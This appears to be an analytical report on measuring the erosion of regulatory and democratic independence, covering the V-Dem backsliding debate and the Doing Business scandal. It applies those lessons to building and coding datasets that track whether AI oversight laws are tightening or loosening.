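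A chief executive who obeys every minister may keep the job for years and so make the agency look independent on these proxy measures. Hanretty and Koop looked at the 26 chief executives who had served for 12 years or more. Eighteen worked at agencies with a vulnerability of zero, and the biographies of the others didn't suggest obedience. That is reassuring for Western Europe, but would be less so in a country where one party stays in power for 16 years.

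Statutes still matter. *Political independence, accountability, and the quality of regulatory decision-making* (Hanretty and Koop, 2017) found that, among competition authorities in 30 OECD countries, formally independent ones did better work. But a score for statutes can move in the wrong direction. The score in the 2012 study ranks terms of more than six years above shorter ones, and it leaves out who appoints the head because answers about this didn't fit the rest of the scale. It would therefore have counted Hungary's longer terms for party loyalists as a gain in independence.

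### Did democracy decline, or did experts become stricter?

V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, relies heavily on country experts to rate how democratic each country is. Its ratings show a global decline in democracy. Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, questioned whether the decline was real. They used indicators that require little judgement, such as how well incumbents do in elections and how many journalists are killed. If leaders around the world were rigging the system in their own favour, they would probably lose elections less often. The indicators showed little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade.

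Little and Meng considered two explanations for the difference. Experts may have become more pessimistic, perhaps because they kept reading that democracy was in danger. Or leaders may have switched to subtler methods that don't affect the counts. Little and Meng couldn't rule out a decline that only expert judgement can detect, but they thought the existing evidence didn't justify claiming one.

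V-Dem's researchers reject the charge that its expert ratings are too pessimistic. In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues dispute that countable indicators can be a standard for checking expert ratings, and point to missing data and doubtful cases in Little and Meng's index.

One test for growing pessimism among V-Dem's experts compared older releases of its data with a newer one. The events of 2010, for example, can't have changed since experts first rated them, so if experts had become more pessimistic, the newer release should give lower scores for the same years. The test would probably miss experts who left their old ratings alone and applied a stricter standard only to recent years.

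Freedom House, which had reported 17 years of decline, also replied. In *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, Gorokhovskaia (2024) argues that the findings differ because Freedom House rates civil liberties as well as electoral competition. Little and Meng had suggested that alarm in the American media might influence experts, many of whom live in the United States. Gorokhovskaia answers that most of Freedom House's analysts work elsewhere.

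*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) reached an intermediate conclusion by using observable facts to predict the scores of three well-known indices. The predicted scores declined later and less than some of the published ones, and the average level of democracy fell modestly at most. Freedom House's scores matched the observable facts worst. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* is more sceptical of a decline, and argues that some observers were disappointed when democracy stopped spreading and mistook this for a decline.

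Little and Meng (2024) write in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that everyone in the debate accepts that some countries are backsliding. The dispute is about the global trend, which matters less to someone who wants to know whether a particular country is in decline.

V-Dem's ratings have continued to fall. According to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), the level of democracy for the average person worldwide is back to its 1978 level. In Western Europe and North America it is the lowest in over 50 years, mainly because of the United States. The University of Gothenburg reports that nearly a quarter of countries were becoming more autocratic in 2025, and Democracy Without Borders cites V-Dem's estimate that 74 percent of people live in autocracies. The report can't settle the argument with Little and Meng because it uses the same kind of expert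 ratings that Little and Meng questioned.

Measuring democracy for the average person also makes the decline look more dramatic, because it gives large countries more weight. Suppose ten countries each score 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one of them has half the total population. If that country falls to 0.4, the average country's score drops to 0.76, but the average person's drops to 0.6. Nuttall (2026), in *Democratic decline deepens in Eastern Europe as global slide to autocracy accelerates*, reports a similar gap in Eastern Europe, where the country average barely fell over the last decade while the level for the average citizen declined.

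Democratic Erosion (2025), a guide to these measures, says that expert ratings are more open to bias, while objective measures may miss parts of the decline that are hard to measure. Counts use the same standard every year, but they wouldn't show the decline if a government claimed to strengthen its audit office while filling it with loyalists. An expert can see what such a change does, but may judge the same change more harshly in 2026 than in 2016.

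Unlike random noise, this kind of drift doesn't average out over more editions. If graders become one point stricter every year, a stable country's scores will fall just as they would if the country declined by one point a year.

A third option is to record individual events, such as the dismissal of a judge or a new limit on a court's powers. The guide recommends event data for following erosion in detail, but warns that it is hard to turn into scores for comparing countries.

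### How insiders changed the World Bank's ranking

A publisher can corrupt its own ranking even when the criteria are detailed and public. The World Bank's Doing Business ranking had inspired thousands of reforms, so governments cared a great deal about their place in it. In June 2020, people inside the bank reported irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions. The bank paused the next edition and began a series of audits. It ended the ranking on 16 September 2021, saying that trust in its research was "vital" (World Bank, 2021).

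The irregularities in the World Bank's Doing Business data affected China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan, according to Khusoko's *World Bank Discontinues Ease of Doing Business Report* (2021). China ranked 78th in the 2018 edition, about the same as the year before, until the bank corrected the data. Conversable Economist's *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021) reports that national governments pressured insiders, who in turn pressured the researchers into changing their findings.

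The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the bank and reviewed some 80,000 documents. Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* reports that the investigators found that the office of Jim Yong Kim, then the bank's president, had pressed for a change in method that would raise China's score. They also made findings about the role of Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, who said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings.

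Readers can see when an index adopts a new method, even if they can't tell why the publisher adopted it, but they can detect a few altered figures for one country only if the publisher releases the underlying data and keeps the old versions. Altered figures can also hide a decline by keeping a country in the same place when it should have fallen several places.

Governments can also improve their scores without cheating. If an index gives points for a regulator with a long fixed term, a government can earn them by extending the term, regardless of who holds the post.

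### Which lessons apply to AI oversight

Scheppele's argument applies to AI oversight almost unchanged. The country with the AI Inspection Act could make three amendments. The first would give the inspectorate's director a nine-year term and allow only a two-thirds vote of parliament to remove her, much as some countries protect their central bankers. The second would let the inspectorate accept tests by accredited developers in place of its own, as aviation authorities do with some aircraft makers. The third would let a developer that appeals against a ban release its model before the court decides, as courts often suspend penalties during appeals.

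Each amendment is defensible on its own. But if the government first appoints a director who opposes inspections, she can accredit every large developer, the next government can't easily replace her, and any ban she does issue takes effect only after the model is in use. A checklist would still record an independent director, compulsory testing and a right of appeal. To notice the loss, an assessor would have to ask whether the inspectorate could still stop a release in practice.

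Deliberate design applies less well to AI oversight. Fidesz hired law firms to draft its plan in pieces before it took office. AI oversight could decline in the same way without a plan, because different ministries and parliaments amend the rules for their own reasons. Many governments also announce deregulation openly. An AI index should therefore measure the combined effect of the changes rather than signs of bad intent.

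The measures of actual independence mostly can't be used yet because AI oversight bodies are so young. The EU's AI Office, for example, dates only from 2024. A body whose first director is still in office has no completed term from which to calculate turnover. If the country has had one change of government since the body opened, the body's political vulnerability can only be 0 or 100 percent. Hanretty and Koop consider a longer record more reliable.

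Long records also have a drawback, since they average over an agency's whole life. If an agency's head stayed on after each of ten changes of government but left after the eleventh, the agency's measured vulnerability would be only 9 percent, even if the latest government had just taken control of it. Researchers could already apply the measures to older regulators with AI duties, such as financial or data protection authorities, but their directors may leave for reasons unrelated to AI.

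AI oversight also has no good equivalent of election results, which come regularly and let anyone see whether the incumbent lost. Orders that stop the release of a model are too rare to serve this purpose. AI indices will therefore have to rely on expert judgement for much of what matters, as GIRAI and the AI Safety Index already do for their scores.

Expert drift may be harder to detect in AI governance indices than in democracy indices. The requirements for an independent court have changed little since 2010, but AI systems have become far more capable. A grader who gives the same rule a lower mark than last year may have correctly noticed that it now covers less of the danger, or may just have become more worried about AI. Publishers could borrow V-Dem's idea of comparing old and new ratings by asking this year's graders to score evidence from an earlier edition, using the risks known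 at that time. If the new marks were lower than the original ones, the graders' standards had probably changed.

V-Dem's choice of average also matters for AI indices, because only a few countries host the developers of the most capable systems. In an index that weights 40 countries equally, a 40-point fall in the United States would lower the world average by one point. If the index weighted countries by their share of the most capable models, and the United States had half of them, the same fall would lower the average by 20 points.

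## Can the data behind these indices be reused to detect decline?

The records behind some indices contain information that the published scores leave out. Stanford's count of G20 laws draws on Digital Policy Alert, which records when a government ends a policy. But as Our World in Data explains, the count includes only enacted laws, so Stanford's charts omit terminations. An analyst could recover them from the source without building a new index.

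The other large collection that suits this work is AGORA, an archive that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) runs with Purdue University and other partners. It holds over 1,000 AI-related laws, regulations and standards, according to CSET's *Expanded Collaboration to Boost Critical AI Governance Data and Tracking Tool*. The table compares both collections with the OECD's Navigator, GIRAI's evidence on each country, and the safety frameworks that companies publish.

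| Source | Main fields | Repeals and amendments | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Policy Alert | Status, dated events, policy area, policy instrument, economic activity | Terminations have their own label and date. A loosening amendment looks like any other adoption. | Free to browse, with some spreadsheet exports. Paid plans announced for April 2026. |
| AGORA | Status and its date, issuing authority, who must comply, 77 thematic tags, full text | Repealed documents can have the status "defunct". No field for amendments. | Open download for non-commercial use |
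| OECD's Navigator | Initiative type, status, start and end year, binding or non-binding | One label covers repeals and amendments. | Free to browse. Entries show the dates of the first and latest edits only. |
| GIRAI | Whether a framework exists, its type, whether it binds, any programmes | No category for revoked frameworks | Readers can compare two editions on 14 indicators. |
| Company safety frameworks | None, only text with a date or version number | Comparing two versions shows every change. | Public, but a company can take old versions down. |

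### How the two collections record the end of a rule

Digital Policy Alert keeps one record for each policy, or "intervention", and lists its steps as dated events. According to *The DPA Activity Tracker Handbook* (Fritz and Giardini, 2025), it covers more than 50 markets. The record for the AI diffusion rule, a US export rule, lists an "adoption" on 13 January 2025 and a "termination" on 12 May, and gives the current status as "revoked". An analyst could collect all such events on AI and compare adoptions with terminations for each country and quarter.

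The law firm Reed Smith, in *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), explains that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it intended to rescind the rule, promised a formal notice, and told staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime. The rule therefore lost its force before it was formally rescinded. Companies had been due to start complying on 15 May, two days after the announcement, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The announcement date is the better one for a measure of oversight, because from then on nobody was going to enforce the rule.

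Amendments are harder to count. Digital Policy Alert's four entries for the EU's digital omnibus would add four to a tally of adoptions minus terminations, even though the law postponed major duties.

AGORA handles large mixed laws better than Stanford's count because its staff split a law such as the annual US defence authorisation act into separate documents for its different AI provisions. Largely because of this splitting, Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* analyses 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, while Stanford counts only 25 from 2016 to 2025. If one section of an act weakened a regulator and another funded research, a coder could give each section its own direction.

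AGORA is less reliable at recording when a law or order ends. Each document has a single status (proposed, enacted or defunct), according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, and somebody has to update it. For example, in July 2026, a year after President Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14141 on AI infrastructure, AGORA's entry for it, *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), still listed it as enacted. AGORA also has an entry for the order that revoked it, *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), so the staff had the information but hadn't changed the older entry.

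Old releases of the dataset help when a document's status was updated. An analyst can download version 1.3.0 (Emerging Technology Observatory, *AGORA Dataset*, 2024) and compare it with version 1.30.0 (Emerging Technology Observatory, *AGORA Dataset*, 2026). The comparison would show any document whose status changed from enacted to defunct in those 20 months. The older release would also still have the document's enactment date, which a repeal overwrites because the downloadable table has only one date field, for the latest status.

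### Recoding seven documents from 2025

Stanford HAI individually describes seven of the 58 federal regulations of 2025. A plain count scores these as 7. To measure direction, a coder can instead score each document +1 if it strengthens public oversight of AI, −1 if it weakens it or is meant to, and 0 if it does neither.

The table applies this rule in order of date. It also includes two withdrawals, marked with an asterisk, which are not among the seven.

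| Date in 2025 | Document | Code | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Justice Department rule on transfers of sensitive personal data | +1 | 1 |
| 13 January | AI diffusion rule on exports of chips and model weights | +1 | 2 |
| 14 January | Order 14141 on AI infrastructure | 0 | 2 |
| 23 January | Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" | −1 | 1 |
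| April | Order on AI education | 0 | 1 |
| May | Rescission of the AI diffusion rule* | −1 | 0 |
| July | Order on exporting American AI technology | 0 | 0 |
| July | Revocation of Order 14141* | 0 | 0 |
| December | Order against state AI laws | −1 | −1 |

Two of the seven documents tighten oversight, two loosen it and three do neither, so their net value is 0. Counting the withdrawals lowers it to −1. The dates are more informative than the total. Both tightening documents came from the Biden administration's last two weeks, and the running total fell from 2 to −1 after Trump took office, while a count of regulations would have kept rising.

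*Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), an order about building permits, revokes Order 14141 in a single sentence. Stanford's table doesn't mention the revocation, so a coder who relied on its descriptions would miss it.

Stanford selected the seven documents, so their total can't represent all 58. But two people could reasonably read all 58.

### Where coders could disagree

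The Justice Department rule is the most doubtful case. It may limit the data available to foreign AI developers, but it restricts data transfers rather than what anyone does with AI, so a coder could reasonably give it a 0.

Order 14141 mainly directs agencies to lease federal land for data centres, but its policy section also calls for better security at the laboratories that build powerful AI and for more work on evaluating risks. A coder might give it +1 for this. The revocation would then count as −1, leaving the final total unchanged. In general, disputes over how to score a rule don't affect the final total if the government both adopts and withdraws the rule within the period and the coder treats both steps consistently.

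The order against state AI laws repeals none of them, so a coder who counts only completed changes would score it 0 and wait for a court or a state legislature to act.

Order 14179 shows why coders should read the original text. According to the OECD's summary, it revoked Biden's Order 14110, but the order's text in the Federal Register (2025) describes Order 14110 as already revoked. Order 14179 still deserves a −1 because it directs agencies to undo actions that conflict with the new policy. But a coder who relied on the summary and later added the earlier order that revoked 14110 would count the same loss twice.

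Depending on how these disagreements are resolved, the total is between −2 and 0 if withdrawals are recorded and between −1 and 2 if they are not. Recording withdrawals therefore does more to establish the total's direction than resolving any of the disagreements would.

### Measuring agreement between coders

The usual check is to have two people code the same documents separately. The share of identical codes is easy to calculate, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

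kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a second coder codes the data rule as 0 and Order 14141 as +1, and otherwise matches the table. The two coders agree on five of the seven documents, or 71 percent. Each used +1 twice, −1 twice and 0 three times, so they would agree by chance on (2/7)² + (2/7)² + (3/7)², or 35 percent. Kappa is (0.71 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), about 0.56. Many researchers want at least 0.7 or 0.8 before they rely on a coding.

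Both coders also reach a net total of 0 for the seven documents, so identical totals don't show that coders agree. The sample is too small for a firm result, since one more disagreement, with the same mix of codes, would cut kappa to 0.34.

AGORA's developers ran a larger test, described in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024). Two separate teams, each with an annotator and a reviewer, decided which of the 77 tags applied to each of 21 documents. The reported agreement between teams averaged 91.4 on Guilford's g and 0.83 on Gwet's AC1, with lows of 71.4 and 0.43 for individual tags.

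These figures are probably mislabeled, with percentage agreement reported as Guilford's g and g reported as AC1. Guilford's g is twice the share of agreements, minus 1. The lowest "g", 71.4, is the percentage for 15 matches in 21 documents, and 2 × 0.714 − 1 is 0.43, the lowest "AC1". The averages fit the same pattern, since 2 × 0.914 − 1 is 0.83. So the teams probably agreed on an average of 91.4 percent of decisions, with a g of 0.83.

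The two teams' rate of agreement overstates how reliable the tags are, because most tags don't apply to most documents. Arnold and colleagues report an average of about 10 tags per document. If both teams applied tags at that rate, they would agree about 77 percent of the time by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be roughly 0.6. The tags are still useful for finding documents, but an analyst should check the text before drawing conclusions from a single tag.

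### Published attempts to code AI laws by strictness

AGORA's tags record what a document is about. The evaluation tag, for example, covers both requiring and encouraging the evaluation of AI systems, so a binding duty and a suggestion can have the same tag. AGORA's reliability figures therefore can't show whether coders would agree on a document's strictness or direction.

Researchers at MIT have coded over 1,000 AGORA documents in more detail. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses their results and a rubric that grades how thoroughly a document covers a subject. "Minimal" coverage of an industry means a few sentences at most, while "good" coverage requires an explicit description of measures, controls or obligations. The rubric grades detail more than strictness, so a one-sentence ban could score below several paragraphs of voluntary procedures.

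Schwab and colleagues come closer to coding strictness, because they record the legal force of each provision. People who know the individual jurisdictions helped verify the findings. The dataset also suits the study of decline. It records confirmed absences, so a provision that a country repealed could change from present to absent instead of disappearing, and the team deposits dated versions that later researchers can compare. The lists of instruments are open, and the records of individual provisions are available on request. But the sample excludes the United States and China.

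Prabhakar and colleagues' five-step scale for enforcement also measures strictness. The nearest precedent for coding direction is Stanford's breakdown of American regulations by approach, which it published in 2024 and then dropped. Anyone who revived it would need to test whether coders agree, since the disputes over the seven documents suggest that direction is harder to code than subject matter.

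### Three objections

Coding direction can cause political disputes. Supporters of the order against state laws, for example, say it prevents a patchwork of conflicting rules. Coders can narrow the dispute by asking only whether a public body ends up with more or less power over AI, not whether that is good. Researchers can also publish the passage behind each code and recruit coders with different politics. The coding will still depend on judgement, which is also the subject of the dispute over expert ratings of democracy, but critics will be able to recode a document they disagree with and see how much the total changes.

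The weights are arbitrary too. The table gives a rule on exporting advanced models the same weight as a rule on personal data. If the data rule counted three times as much as each of the other documents, the final total would be +1 instead of −1. No statistical method can determine which weight is right. An analyst can avoid the problem by listing the documents and reporting separately that two steps tightened oversight and three loosened it. Readers who care most about the most capable systems would then see that the diffusion rule, which covered those systems, is gone, and that the only remaining rule that tightened oversight is about data.

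Most of these sources lack records of enforcement and budgets, which is the most serious objection to reusing them. Digital Policy Alert tracks enforcement actions and court rulings on data, digital competition and content, which could show whether some regulators with AI duties are still active. AGORA covers only written documents and excludes general laws that don't directly address AI, so it would probably miss a finance law that cut a regulator's whole budget without mentioning AI. The decision not to enforce the diffusion rule is on record because the government announced it. If officials had stopped enforcing it without an announcement, none of the five sources would necessarily have changed.

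Coding doesn't solve this problem because it requires a document. An analyst would have to add agencies' annual reports, staff numbers and budgets, starting with the few bodies that have binding authority over AI.

### What each source can still establish

Digital Policy Alert can show that a government formally ended a policy, and roughly when. In 2024, its AI pages also had filters for binding and implemented policies, which can separate rules in force from plans. Digital Policy Alert's breadth makes it the best starting point for comparing countries. Free access may shrink, however, as Digital Policy Alert (2026) said that its database of over 23,000 interventions would be free to query through the AI model Claude only during a trial period.

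AGORA is better for following the United States in depth. It is meant to include every federal AI law, regulation and executive order since 2020, within a few months of adoption, with the text needed to code them. Its coverage of states and other countries is patchy, so a repeal there may have happened even if AGORA doesn't list it.

An OECD entry shows what a government was willing to state about its own policy. If an official contact marks a law as ended or non-binding, the government can hardly dispute that status. The Navigator has no edit history, but an analyst could save a copy of each entry every month and compare the copies to find postponed start dates.

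GIRAI's evidence can reveal the loss of a binding framework between editions, but can only date it to within about two years. A researcher would still have to find out whether the government repealed the framework or the new edition's researchers overlooked it.

Company frameworks allow the most exact comparison, because the whole text is available. Analysts can apply the same three codes to individual promises. If a promise to test safeguards changes from "will" to "may", it gets −1. A new promise gets +1, and a reworded promise with the same meaning gets 0. Analysts should save each version on the day it appears, because otherwise they depend on the company to keep old versions online.
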